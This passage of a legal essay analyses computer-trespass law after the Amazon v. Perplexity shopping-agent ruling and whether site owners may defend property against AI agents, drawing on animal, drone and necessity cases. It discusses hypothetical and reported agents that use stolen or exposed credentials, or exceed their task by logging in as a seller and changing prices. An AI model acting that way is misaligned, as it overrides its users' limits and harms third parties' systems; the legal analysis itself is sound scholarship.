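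Smith began with the statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. He read "whoever" to mean a person, which excludes the Assistant because it is a tool. Following *Van Buren*, he took "access" to mean entering a computer system. The user's browser enters Amazon's system, while Perplexity's servers only receive pictures and return instructions. He concluded that the user accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

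The point about tools ruled out only the Assistant as the one who accessed Amazon. The definition Smith cited, which comes from federal firearms law, expressly includes corporations, so the panel still had to choose between the user and Perplexity. It did so based on the software's design. ZwillGen reports Amazon's argument that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers sent it instructions for navigating the site. The panel thought that sending instructions was different from accessing the site.

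This reasoning is least convincing under California's computer-crime statute, which also covers anyone who causes another person's access. Perplexity's instructions seem to be at least one cause of the Assistant opening each page. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the panel accepted that the state law was broader but concluded that the two claims "rise and fall together".

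The panel also worried that, on Amazon's reading, ordinary people might have committed a crime by letting their browser shop for them. Courts resolve real doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that, on harm, the panel found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing and its claim that the Assistant might choose a worse product or price weak and abstract.

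Smith limited the decision's scope. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes him as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The panel did not rule on tort claims or on agents with a different design. A developer whose own servers contact the website, or that exercises more control over its agent, might still count as accessing the site. A footnote preserved Amazon's ability to regulate its users through its terms of service. The panel judged Amazon's chances of success on an early record, so the trial court could reach a different result if the facts turn out differently.

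On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona's *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the panel's ruling in place on 10 September.

Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court on 21 September. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with its own servers' activity. The panel's decision depended on its understanding that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so evidence that they do would reopen the CFAA claim. No later ruling appears to have settled the accusation.

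Amazon also began blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Muse's users saw a message saying that continued access by an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to as customers. Constantin observes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

### Whose permission counts

The panel decided the case on "access", so it left open whether a site's refusal can override its user's consent. Both sides of that question have good arguments.

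Sites can argue from ownership that a customer's account gives the customer a right to use Amazon's servers only on Amazon's conditions, and that the customer cannot pass on more than that. The court in *Power Ventures* made a similar comparison with a bank, where owning the jewellery in a safe deposit box does not entitle a customer to decide who may enter the building. Sites also have to deal with the consequences when something goes wrong. In its letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon also complained that Perplexity was hiding the agent from the systems Amazon uses to manage security risks.

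This complaint about concealment is the most persuasive part of the sites' case. A site that can't recognise agents can't admit the useful ones and slow or exclude the rest. It has to either admit everything or use crude filters that also shut out people. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which in her view should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for an app that sells the restaurant's meals to the public, but it fits less well when a single customer uses a program to place an order from their own account.

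Users can reply that the site has already authorised them to use it, and that the Assistant views pages and buys goods only as its user may. People have long used software to fill in forms, remember passwords and read pages aloud, and nobody thinks they need each website's consent. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. On this view, the law should presume that a person authorised to use a site may choose their software, and the site should have to show why a particular program is different.

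In *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), the law professor Orin Kerr argues that a requirement such as a password separates the closed parts of the web from the open ones. He doesn't think blocking a network address is enough, because addresses change all the time for innocent reasons. In his view, someone who logs in with another person's password is authorised while acting on that person's behalf, but trespasses when acting for their own purposes. By this reasoning, a shopping agent would be authorised to buy what its user asked for, but would probably be trespassing if it also copied the site's catalogue for its developer.

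The users' strongest argument is that if a site's refusal is enough to make access criminal, every site can write its own criminal law and change it by sending a letter. A company could use that power against a product that threatens its advertising, as Perplexity accuses Amazon of doing, or against critics. In a brief described in Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union and others warned that Amazon's interpretation would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), with Mozilla and others, also supported Perplexity, and the panel drew much of its description of the technology from their brief.

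These arguments conflict less than they appear to, because they answer different questions. The site has a strong case that it may keep an agent out, and the user has a strong case that nobody should go to prison, or pay damages under a hacking statute, when the site fails to do so. The Restatement rule shows that the law can separate the two questions, since it lets an owner resist contact for which the owner could not sue. Under that approach, Amazon could keep blocking the Assistant, and Perplexity could keep trying to get through without committing a crime. A real drawback is that this technical contest would have no clear end. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, accepts that site owners need legal support against hostile attacks but expects them to claim more than they need.

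Courts may before long hold the developer responsible, too. Goldman cites Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, a company that supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets and, on his reading, helped them avoid being blocked. That result is hard to explain if the user is always the one who acts. Goldman suggests that courts may look at how much a supplier does for its users and treat it as the responsible party once it does enough, though nobody has yet identified that threshold.

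The August ruling is therefore less important to a third party facing an unwanted agent than the publicity suggests. Defence of property depends mainly on permission, and the ruling determined which person had probably accessed Amazon but not whether that person had permission.

### Four agents

Some shopping agents work through the user's browser, as the Assistant does. In the nine states of the Ninth Circuit, the developer of such an agent is unlikely to be an intruder under the CFAA. The user's position is uncertain. Amazon's terms forbid using the agent, but *Power Ventures* held that breaking a site's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA, and the panel plainly did not want to treat shoppers as criminals. A user who continues after a personal warning has a weaker defence.

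A site's operator probably cannot sue for trespass to chattels unless the agent impairs the operator's computers. Without impairment, the operator may still treat the agent as unwelcome after clearly stating that it is. This would justify only the mildest forms of resistance, most of which need no privilege.

A small change in design could produce a different answer. The retailer described earlier runs its price-comparison agent on a rented server that contacts suppliers directly, not through a customer's browser. A court would have little trouble finding that the retailer itself was accessing the suppliers' computers through its tool, and would then have to decide whether that access was authorised. The panel expressly left agents of this kind for another case.

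A crawler usually has no user with an account, so it cannot rely on an account holder's permission. Many site owners use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to avoid certain pages, but crawlers can ignore it. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) reports that Amazon added six AI-related crawlers to its file in August 2025. A crawler that ignores the file on public pages is probably not an intruder under the CFAA, since the Ninth Circuit doubted in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that the statute protects pages anyone can open without a password. However, it becomes a trespasser under tort law if it overloads the server or threatens to.

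It remains uncertain whether a harmless crawler that ignores a site's robots.txt file is an intruder for the purposes of defence of property. *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* suggests that it could be, because the court took eBay's notice to automated visitors as evidence that they had no permission. A site has a better case if it has also written to the crawler's operator, or if it has blocked the crawler and the operator has found a way around the block. The file alone is much weaker evidence that the site refused permission, because no person may ever have read it.

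An agent that logs in with stolen credentials is an intruder under every theory discussed here. The site's operator has not admitted it, and the account's owner has not asked it to do anything. The login it got past is the kind of gate that *Van Buren* and Kerr treat as decisive. The agents at Hugging Face were in this position even where customers had left the keys exposed, because exposing a key does not give strangers permission to use it.

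A site may find it harder to tell stolen credentials from shared ones. A person who gives an assistant their password has at least consented to its use, but a thief could log in with the same password from the same unfamiliar server. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store its customers' credentials. Meta says that users' details go into secure storage and that Muse can use them without seeing them. Neither statement would help a security team decide within a few minutes whether a particular customer had consented.

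The last agent starts with a legitimate task and goes beyond it. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest printer on a shopping site. If the agent buys ten printers, it has exceeded its instructions but used only the access that the user's account allows. The user has a serious complaint, and the site may have to refund the order, but the agent has not intruded on the site's computers. If the agent instead finds a seller's password and logs in to change the price, it has entered a part of the system closed to its user. It is then an intruder, like the agent with stolen credentials, even though it first entered the site with permission.

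The CFAA fits the second version of this case badly. Neither the user nor the developer intended to enter the seller's account, and under the August ruling the developer may not have accessed anything. The agent cannot be the offender because it is not a person. Cooley notes that the panel left room for a different result where an agent has greater autonomy, but the statute would still require somebody's intention. A court could therefore find that nobody had violated the CFAA while a program was changing prices in a stranger's account. The site's operator would still not have consented to the interference, and would want to stop the agent before working out who was to blame.

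## Defence of property against a machine that acts on its own

The site's operator would not need to identify a person at fault before acting. Courts have long let people defend their property against animals, which cannot commit crimes or pay damages. The same privilege probably covers a program that alters someone else's records without being told to, although some of its conditions are hard to apply to software.

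### What a defender must show

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* covers force against people and harm to goods in separate sections. Section 77 lets an owner use reasonable, nondeadly force against a person who intrudes on land or goods. The owner must reasonably believe that nothing milder will work, and must first ask the intruder to stop unless asking would be useless or too late. Section 260 lets people damage or destroy someone else's goods to protect their own property. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Man arrested for shooting down a neighbor's drone* quotes that section's conditions: the act must be necessary, or reasonably seem so, and the harm it does must not be unreasonable compared with the harm threatened.

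Stopping an AI agent usually harms a machine, a program or some files, so section 260 fits more closely than the rule on force against people. Section 260 is so short, though, that a court would probably also consult that rule and older cases about animals.

Under both sections, the defender must possess the property but need not own it. In 2020 the American Law Institute, which writes the Restatements, drafted a new version of the rule on defending property against people, *Defense of Actor's Interest in Possession of Land and Personal Property*. The draft requires only a better right to possession than the intruder has, so a tenant may defend a rented flat against a burglar.

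The interference must also be happening or about to happen. *Breedlove v. Hardy* quotes a North Carolina rule that lets a farmer kill a dog if his own animal is in "imminent" danger or its safety is "presently menaced", so he can't kill a dog for past harm alone.

Section 260 does not mention a request to stop, but a defender who could have solved the problem by asking will struggle to show that damage was necessary. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft criminal code, normally requires a request, but a defender may skip it if they believe it would be useless, dangerous or too slow to prevent substantial harm (*§ 20.05 Model Penal Code*).

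Finally, the defender may use no more force than is needed to protect the property. In a 1949 Arkansas Supreme Court case, a landowner set his bulldog on a trespassing cow, and the bites destroyed her value as a milk cow. The court held that he could use only the force necessary to drive the cattle off. He argued that he had not known the dog was vicious, a defence that often protects dog owners, but the court thought this irrelevant because the dog was obeying his command. A court would probably reject the same argument from a company that sent its own defensive agent after an intruder.

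### Why a thing gets less protection than a person

A farmer may shoot a dog to save a goat, but may not shoot a thief who is carrying the goat away, because the law places human life and bodily safety above property. Money can replace a dog or a server, so if a defender destroys a machine by mistake, a court can order compensation that at least roughly covers the loss.

Section 260 still compares the harm done with the harm threatened, so it does not allow a company to wreck an expensive server to prevent a trivial nuisance. Damaging a machine can also hurt people. A defender who knew that an agent was controlling a hospital's pumps or a building's heating could not treat crashing it as mere damage to goods.

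### Dogs, pigeons and blameless owners

Much of the case law concerns dogs. In Alabama, a man named McKown shot a dog that was attacking his goat, and the dog's owner sued him. Several dogs joined the attack and the goat died, according to an earlier ruling in the dispute, the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Crow v. McKown* (1915). The dog was worth at least $50 and the goat probably no more than $2, according to the Alabama Court of Appeals' *Kershaw v. McKown* (1915). The jury nevertheless found for McKown.

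The Supreme Court of Alabama upheld the verdict in *Kershaw v. McKown* (1916). McKown's right to shoot the dog depended on the circumstances he faced, including the likely loss and how imminent the danger appeared, and not on whether the owner had known that the dog was dangerous. The court left the relative value of the animals for the jury to consider. In *Ex Parte Minor* (1919), about a dog killed to protect guinea fowl, it declined to turn relative value into a fixed rule.

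The owner's ignorance mattered a great deal if the victim wanted compensation. Under the traditional common law, the keeper of a domesticated animal was strictly liable only if he knew that the animal was dangerous. The New South Wales Law Reform Commission's *Report on Civil Liability for Animals* (1970) mentions a zoo camel that bit a child's hand. The zoo escaped strict liability because English courts class camels as domesticated. That limit on the zoo's liability did not mean that the child's parents had to leave the camel alone.

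The same separation helps third parties who face AI agents. If an operator tested its agent carefully and had no reason to expect trouble, a court might refuse to make it pay for the damage, but the victim would still not have to let the damage continue. The operator's innocence does not remove the privilege, though it may affect how a defender should treat the operator's property.

The English Court of Appeal set out the conditions more fully in *Cresswell v Sirl* (1948), where the defendant had shot a dog that was threatening his sheep. He had to prove that the dog was attacking the sheep, or that it would renew an attack if left at large and so put them in real and imminent danger. He also had to prove that only shooting would have worked, or that he had reasonably thought so.

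In *Hamps v Darby* (1948), a farmer shot homing pigeons that were eating his crops. He lost because he had not shown that he needed to shoot them when he might have scared them away. Crops can still qualify for protection. In the Illinois Appellate Court's *Lipe v. Blackwelder*, an 1887 case about a hound shot in a wheat field, the hound's owner argued that the law allows less force to protect wheat than to protect livestock. The court upheld the verdict for the landowner anyway. A company defending its records against an AI agent can cite this case, because a database is more like a crop than like livestock.

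Parliament later replaced part of the common law with section 9 of the Animals Act 1971, which protects a person who kills or injures a dog to defend livestock in either of two situations. In the first, the dog is worrying the livestock or about to, and there is no other reasonable means of stopping it. In the second, the dog has been worrying livestock and is still nearby, nobody is in control of it, and there is no practicable way to find its owner. Reasonable belief that either situation exists is enough, but the defender must report the killing or injury to the police within 48 hours.

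The Lord Chancellor explained the need for the rule in the House of Lords (1969). Dogs had killed or injured more than 54,000 sheep in England and Wales between 1961 and 1966. He said that a dog that has acquired a taste for sheep is almost impossible to cure, and that a farmer cannot find out from a stray dog who owns it.

These reasons apply unevenly to software. A developer can correct a faulty agent, which is a reason not to destroy it if blocking it will work until then. Some agents can identify their owners, while others, like the dog, give no indication of who owns them. The reporting rule would work well for software, because a company that had to promptly report stopping an agent would leave a record that the owner could later find.

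Farmers can also face criminal charges. In *Isted v. Crown Prosecution Service* (Queen's Bench Division, 1997), a neighbour's dog had got into Mark Isted's pig pen and was barking, teeth bared, about a metre from a pig. Isted's lodger shouted at the dog without effect. Isted then fetched his shotgun and, making no attempt to drive the dog away, shot it from twenty yards. The dog survived, and magistrates fined Isted £300 for causing it unnecessary suffering.

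The appeal judges upheld the conviction and agreed that section 9 did not apply, because it covers only civil proceedings. One of them said that Isted might have had a stronger defence to a charge of criminal damage. English law allows a defence to that charge if the defendant honestly believed that his property needed immediate protection and that his response was reasonable, even if he had no good grounds for the belief.

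The burden of proof can also vary. In *Cresswell v Sirl*, the man who fired had to justify doing so. In a Massachusetts criminal trial, the prosecution has to disprove defence of property beyond reasonable doubt, according to the state's jury instruction, *Defense of Property* (2024).

### Robots and drones

In *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones* (2015), Froomkin and Colangelo consider how these rules apply to machines. They summarise their argument in *Self-defense against overflying drones* (The Volokh Conspiracy). They argue that because the law treats a robot as property, a person threatened by one may respond as they reasonably could to any other dangerous object, including in ways that would be unreasonable against a human being.

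If the robot threatens only property, the test is largely whether the benefit of stopping it outweighs the harm. The defender generally may not cause more harm than the threatened property is worth, though courts should allow for decisions made in haste or with poor information. It also matters how urgent the threat is, whether the defender has a milder option and whether the response endangers bystanders. A drone that only flies over someone's land causes so little loss that the owner may not damage it. Shooting it down is even harder to justify in a city because of the danger from its fall.

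Froomkin and Colangelo would allow much more force in defence of privacy. A spying drone will be gone before a court can act, and its victim cannot know what will happen to the pictures. An agent that copies customer records raises the same problem, because a court cannot easily recover the data once it has spread. But a broad privilege is riskier when the defender cannot tell whether the machine is spying. Froomkin and Colangelo acknowledge that some property owners will overreact, and propose markings and a registry to reduce the uncertainty.

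Their cost comparison also depends on knowing what the robot is worth. In an interview for GE's *Robot Law Preventing Serious and Subtle Threats*, Froomkin said that the fancier a drone looks, the weaker the right to damage it. He and Colangelo worry that manufacturers would respond by making cheap robots look expensive. Software has no appearance to judge by, so a defender sees a network address and a series of requests, which might come from a student's experiment or from the system that orders a factory's parts.

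A destroyed drone is lost to its owner, but an operator can often restart a crashed agent from a saved copy within minutes. Crashing the agent may therefore do the operator very little harm, though it may also gain the defender very little. The operator's loss is serious mainly when the crash destroys unsaved work or affects other programs on the same machine.

Ryan Calo, a law professor who specialises in robots, expects less sympathy from the courts. He said in Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?* that tort law generally "frowns on self-help", and that a person who destroyed a drone would probably need to show a physical threat to themselves, to someone else or perhaps to their property. Data theft threatens no physical damage, so Calo's version of the privilege would give much less protection to a company whose customers' records are being stolen.

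The drone cases do not settle the disagreement. In *Joe v. McBay*, a California small-claims case, the defendant had told his son to shoot down a neighbour's drone. The judge awarded the neighbour $850 and held that the shooting was unreasonable whether or not the drone was over the defendant's land. The ruling binds no other court and gives little guidance on when a shooting could be reasonable. It is also hard to reconcile with Froomkin and Colangelo's argument that location matters because a drone outside the property may not be intruding.

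The federal court in *Boggs v. Merideth* did not decide whether William Merideth had a privilege to shoot down David Boggs's drone or how far up a landowner's rights extend, although the case had looked more promising as a precedent. Merideth shot down the drone in Kentucky in 2015, and a state judge dismissed the criminal charges against him. Boggs then sued in federal court for the value of the drone and a declaration that it had not been trespassing. In 2017 the federal judge dismissed the case because it was a dispute about state property law that did not belong in federal court.

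### Whether a machine can attack unlawfully

A different objection is that nobody can act in self-defence against a machine, because self-defence is a response to an unlawful attack and a machine has no legal duties to break. The German criminal code refers to an "unlawful attack", and the American Model Penal Code refers to unlawful force by another person. In *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, Hörnle asks whether this wording requires a human attacker and leaves the question open.

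Whether a machine counts as an attacker matters in practice in Germany, where self-defence does not require proportionality. A person may destroy something valuable to stop an unlawful attack on a comparatively minor interest. Hörnle's example is a very expensive drone taking pictures. Its victim may shoot it down if the drone counts as an attacker. Otherwise, the victim may have to rely on necessity, which requires weighing the harm on each side and may not justify the shooting.

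The argument for requiring a human attacker is that German law gives defenders wide freedom because the attacker has chosen to do wrong and could stop at any time. A malfunctioning robot has made no such choice, and its owner may have done nothing wrong. The argument against is that the victim suffers the same invasion whether or not a person intended it, and often can't tell whether someone is controlling the machine.

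The case is easier when a person deliberately uses a machine to attack. Hörnle treats a robot that someone uses to commit a crime as that person's tool, like a gun, so the human would be the attacker. The hardest case is an agent that exceeds its instructions, such as the shopping agent that logs in as a seller and changes prices. The argument for requiring a human attacker seems stronger there, because it would be harsh to drop all proportionality limits against an owner who neither wanted nor expected the attack.

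American tort law largely avoids the problem. The test under Section 260 is whether the damage was necessary to protect property, and it does not require anyone to have acted unlawfully. McKown did not have to show that the dog had acted unlawfully. An interference is wrongful for this purpose if the property's owner has not permitted it and no other legal right supports it, so an agent's interference can be wrongful even if its operator is blameless.

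### An agent in a company's database

Suppose a wholesaler keeps its records in a database on a rented cloud server. At three in the morning, an agent logs in with a supplier's stolen password, copies a helper program onto the server and starts overwriting customers' delivery addresses. Its main program runs on a machine the wholesaler does not control, and nothing in the agent's traffic identifies the operator.

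As with any block, the wholesaler needs no privilege to revoke the password and end the session. It might need one to delete the helper program, and it would certainly need one to crash the operator's machine.

It is unclear whether the wholesaler possesses anything that section 260 protects. The cloud provider owns the server, and the section covers land and goods, which may not include records by themselves. The wholesaler's best argument is that its contract gives it the use of part of a physical machine and that the agent is interfering with that use. If a court rejected this, the wholesaler would be relying on the less settled idea that electronic records are themselves property that it may defend. The provider could more easily claim to be defending its own machine.

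Overwriting addresses is plainly an actual interference. If the agent had logged in but changed nothing yet, the wholesaler could still argue that harm was imminent, since the agent's next command might delete the whole database in under a second, whereas a farmer who sees a dog at the far end of a field has longer to think. Speed matters less if the wholesaler has backups that can restore every record within an hour. The threatened harm is then an hour's disruption, and the wholesaler has less reason to take drastic action.

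### Asking software to stop

Asking a human intruder to leave gives the person a chance to go before anyone uses force. Software may also respond to being told to stop. Many programs stop when a server returns a standard message refusing their request, and an agent built on a language model may stop if told in plain words that it has no permission to continue.

Such a sentence may not stop an agent. Careful developers train agents to ignore instructions they find on websites, because criminals use hidden instructions to hijack them. An agent that ignores a stranger's order to stop may be working as its developer intended. A formal refusal from the server, or a message to the operator, is clearer evidence that the wholesaler tried to stop the agent.

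The wholesaler can message the operator only if it can find out who the operator is. If the agent gives a contact address, the wholesaler will find it hard to claim that asking was impossible, though a message is useless if the operator's office is closed while the damage is happening. In the example, the wholesaler does not have to ask, because it does not know who the operator is and is losing data with every command.

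The animal cases suggest that a court would care less about the words of a request than about whether the defender tried something mild. Isted's lodger had once made Lily run away by shouting at her, but Isted used a gun without trying that first. Pigeons cannot understand a request, but the farmer in *Hamps v Darby* could have frightened them. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is ending the session, which takes no longer than sending a request and works whether or not the agent can understand anything.

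The defender's request must also be honest. Telling the agent "you do not have permission to use this system" is a request to desist, but impersonating its owner and ordering it to delete its files is an attack on the owner's property, and would need the same justification as any other attack.

### How much force the wholesaler needs

Deleting the helper program should be easy to justify because it is running on the wholesaler's server without permission and may let the agent return. The wholesaler should still keep a copy.

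Crashing the operator's machine is far harder to defend. If revoking the password ends the interference, the crash was unnecessary, however malicious the operator is. Effective security therefore weakens a company's case for acting outside its own system. A company with poor security might need more force, but a court would probably ask whether ordinary precautions could have avoided that need.

The case for an outside measure is strongest when every reasonable measure on the wholesaler's own systems has failed. Suppose the agent keeps returning with new passwords and damages more records each time, and the wholesaler can't disconnect the database without cutting off hospitals that rely on it. Crashing the machine might then satisfy the common-law test of necessity. The wholesaler would still have to show that it had the right machine and that the crash would not do more harm than it prevented.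 The crash could also be a crime under the CFAA, and the Restatement can't override a federal statute.

Automatic countermeasures add a risk because no person checks the circumstances when they operate. The American Law Institute's draft has a rule for mechanical devices that use force against people. The device must be reasonably necessary and proportionate, and must not be likely to cause serious injury. Its owner must also warn probable intruders unless people customarily use that kind of device. The rule does not cover damage to machines, but a court could apply similar reasoning to a program that counterattacks. Unlike automatic blocking, automatic destruction of the sender's computer is not customary on the internet.

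### When the danger has passed

The privilege lasts as long as the threat, which may be longer than the agent's session. If the helper program is still running on the wholesaler's server, or the agent is trying other stolen passwords, the wholesaler can argue that the interference is continuing. *Cresswell v Sirl* supports this because it covers a dog that is likely to renew its attack. But the danger must still be real and imminent, so a suspicion that the operator might try again next month is not enough, though it is a reason to change the passwords.

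The government's bill for the Animals Act would have let a farmer shoot an ownerless dog that was making off after worrying livestock, but the Act as passed requires the dog to be still in the vicinity. By analogy, an agent is still in the vicinity while it has a program or a working account on the victim's system, and has left once it has lost all access and is running quietly on its operator's machine.

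In *Charles M. Allen v. Nathan B. Camp*, the defendant killed a dog days after it had done harm, when its owner had already tied it up at home. The Alabama court held that the killing was wrongful and the owner could sue. The dog could not hurt anyone where it was, so the killing was retaliation. By the same reasoning, Hugging Face could not have claimed defence of property if it had damaged OpenAI's servers after OpenAI came forward. By then, Hugging Face had removed the agents from its own systems and could ask a court for compensation.

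Retaliation is not defence, even if the victim hopes it will discourage future attacks. It may do so, but people could justify almost any act of revenge on that ground. A victim that wants to punish an operator also has time to go to court, unlike a farmer who sees a dog among his sheep.

### Keeping an agent's data until somebody pays

An old English remedy let landowners seize cattle that strayed onto their land and keep them until their owner paid for the damage. By 1969 the Lord Chancellor regarded it as virtually obsolete, partly because landowners had to feed the animals but could not sell them. The Animals Act abolished the remedy for animals and created a more limited right to detain stray livestock. The landowner must notify the police within 48 hours, look after the animals and return them when their owner offers enough to cover the claim.

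English law still has the old remedy for objects, and Froomkin and Colangelo ask whether a landowner could use something like it to hold a trespassing autonomous car. The remedy requires actual damage, so in *Arthur v Anker* (1995) the Court of Appeal refused to apply it to wheel-clamping in a private car park, where the parked car had caused none. The court allowed the clamping anyway because the driver had seen a warning notice and so accepted the risk. Parliament has since banned most clamping on private land.

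A website's owner could post a similar notice saying that they will hold the data of any unauthorised agent until the agent's operator pays a fee. The owner would have to show that the operator knew of the notice and accepted it, and a visit by the agent would be weak evidence of either.

Data also makes poor security. An operator that has another copy loses nothing when the wholesaler keeps one. If the wholesaler holds the only copy, a demand for money begins to look like a ransom and could expose the wholesaler to an extortion charge. The files might also belong to another victim of the same agent, who owes the wholesaler nothing. Keeping a copy as evidence is much safer, as long as the wholesaler does not demand payment for returning it.

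### Taking back stolen data

A company whose data has left its system may want to retrieve it. The law limits recapture, the forcible recovery of goods, more strictly than defence of property. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts, § 100* (1965), a person who uses force to retake goods must have possessed them before, be entitled to have them back immediately and act promptly after losing them. They must normally ask for the goods first, and may use only reasonable force that is unlikely to cause serious injury.

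Recapture also gives less protection to a person who makes a mistake. Someone who reasonably but wrongly believes that the conditions for recapture exist does not have the privilege unless the other side knowingly caused that belief. A company that broke into the wrong server to recover its files could therefore lose this defence even if it had investigated carefully.

The rules on recapture fit stolen data badly. A thief who copies a customer list leaves the original where it was, so the company has nothing to retake. It wants to destroy the thief's copy, which recapture was never meant to cover. The rules fit better if the agent has moved the only copy elsewhere, because the company has then lost possession in the ordinary sense.

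The Restatement takes no position on whether an owner may use force to stop somebody from destroying the owner's goods when a court order would come too late. Its drafters found no cases on the point but thought that a court might well allow such force. An agent about to erase the only copy of a hospital's records would be a strong case for allowing it, at least under tort law.

A person also has a privilege to enter someone else's land to collect their own goods. *Shehyn v. United States* adopted the Restatement's version, which allows entry at a reasonable time and in a reasonable manner if the goods did not get there through their owner's consent or wrongdoing. A company might argue by analogy that it may log in to a stranger's server to retrieve its own files. The analogy is weak because logging in to a server, unlike crossing a field to collect a ball, may expose the private data of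 everyone who uses it.

Hugging Face would have little defence under these rules if it had taken the agents' logs from the Modal customer's machine without permission. The agents had created the logs there, so Hugging Face had never possessed them and could not recapture them. It could claim defence of property only if it had needed the logs to end a continuing intrusion, for example to find out which passwords the agents still held. Taking them only to reconstruct the attack afterwards would have required the customer's consent or a court order.

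## Necessity: harming an innocent party's property to prevent greater harm

The July agents used a Modal customer's machine as a base, though the customer had attacked nobody. If Hugging Face had disabled the machine, it could at least have pleaded defence of property, because the attack was coming from there. That defence does not clearly cover damage to something that plays no part in the attack, such as the customer's own program on the same machine. A company that could stop an agent only by causing such damage would have to plead necessity.

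A blameless owner can lose under either privilege. Which one applies depends on whether the damaged property was itself the threat. The dog McKown shot was attacking his goat. If he had broken a neighbour's fence to get a stake for driving the dog off, he would have had to rely on necessity, because the fence posed no threat.

### Private and public necessity

American law distinguishes private necessity, which protects particular people or their property, from public necessity, which averts a disaster to the community. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* has two sections on each, one about entering land and one about taking or damaging goods.

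Section 263, on private necessity, lets a person damage another's goods if doing so is, or reasonably seems, necessary to protect someone's person or property from serious harm. The act is lawful, but a person who does it for their own benefit or a third person's must pay for the damage. Lawyers therefore call this an incomplete privilege.

Section 262, on public necessity and goods, imposes no duty to pay. *Barton-Barnes, Inc. v. State*, a New York appeal about a vehicle the State had disposed of, quotes the section's test that the act must be, or reasonably seem, necessary "for the purpose of avoiding a public disaster". The court added that a defendant ordinarily need only show that the thing itself has become dangerous and that somebody needs to intervene. A server spreading a destructive program might meet that description.

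The harm averted must also be "substantially equal or greater" than the harm done, according to Sussmann's *The Defence of Private Necessity and the Problem of Compensation*.

### Two storms

Sylvester Ploof alleged that on 13 November 1904 a sudden storm caught him on Lake Champlain in a loaded sloop with his wife and two children. He alleged that he tied up at Henry Putnam's island dock, that Putnam's servant cast the sloop off, and that the storm drove it ashore, destroying it and injuring the family. Putnam argued that these allegations would not support a claim even if true. Munson (1908), in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam*, rejected that argument for the Supreme Court of Vermont. On the facts alleged, necessity justified the mooring, so Putnam could be liable for his servant's act.

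Necessity therefore limits how an owner may respond, and that limit is hard to apply when the property is a computer. If a rescuer may lawfully enter a customer's server to stop an agent, a customer who cuts off the rescuer's access might be liable for the damage that follows. A court would have good reason not to extend *Ploof* that far, because a customer who finds a stranger logged in to its server can't easily tell a rescuer from a thief, whereas Putnam's servant could see a boat in a storm.

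Putnam's dock was undamaged, as far as the opinion shows. The question of payment arose a year later, when the steamship *Reynolds* damaged a dock in Duluth. The ship finished unloading at about ten at night on 27 November 1905, with the wind at fifty miles an hour and rising, and no tug would come out. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced each line that broke or frayed, sometimes with a thicker one, while the waves threw the hull against the dock. A jury put the damage at $500.

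The Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910) accepted that the crew had shown good judgment and that leaving the dock would have been highly imprudent. It still made the shipowner pay for the damage, because the crew had deliberately protected the ship in a way that harmed the dock. The shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock. The court compared the case to taking a valuable cable from the dock to secure the ship. Everyone would expect the cable's owner to recover its value.

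Two judges dissented in the case, *Vincent v. Lake Erie*. Judge Lewis pointed out that, on the majority's reasoning, the shipowner would have escaped liability if the crew had used the stronger lines from the start. He also thought that a dock owner who contracts with ships accepts the risk of storms. A company that damaged a stranger's server could not rely on the second argument, because the server's owner has no contract with it.

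### Why a lawful act can still cost money

Immanuel Kant denied that an emergency could make a wrongful act lawful. *Tracing the Permission to Act in Necessity in the Germanic Tradition* (Messner-Kreuzbauer, 2024) describes how German-speaking lawyers moved away from that view during the nineteenth century. Hegel argued that a person who dies loses all their rights, while an owner who loses one possession can still own others. Later writers argued that members of a society owe one another some help.

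Messner-Kreuzbauer explains the duty to pay by separating two rights that ownership usually gives, the right to keep others out and the right to compensation. An emergency can suspend the right to keep others out without removing the right to compensation. The dock's owner could not turn the ship away but could still claim for the damage.

Graziano (2023), in *The Stewardship Model of Necessity*, finds an older basis for the privilege in medieval ideas of property. Landowners had a duty to use their land well for the community, and the poor could take what an owner wrongly failed to give them. This explains why people in need may take another's property, but it explains less well why they should pay for it, since they are taking only what the owner already owed them.

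The duty to pay also gives a company a reason to compare the damage from wrecking a server with the loss it hopes to avoid, and to look for a cheaper solution. If the customer bore the cost, the company could ignore it.

### A house in the path of a fire

On 24 December 1849, John Geary, San Francisco's chief magistrate, blew up a house and store to stop a fire from spreading through the city. The owners, Pascal Surocco and others, were still carrying out their goods. They sued for $65,000 and won $7,500 at trial, but the Supreme Court of California ruled against them in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853).

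The fire reached the site within minutes, so the building would have burned anyway. The court refused payment even for goods the owners might have saved, because waiting for people to remove their belongings would often make a demolition useless. The court also held that the state's constitutional duty to pay for private property it takes for public use did not apply, because Geary had destroyed the house for the benefit of individuals or the city, not the state.

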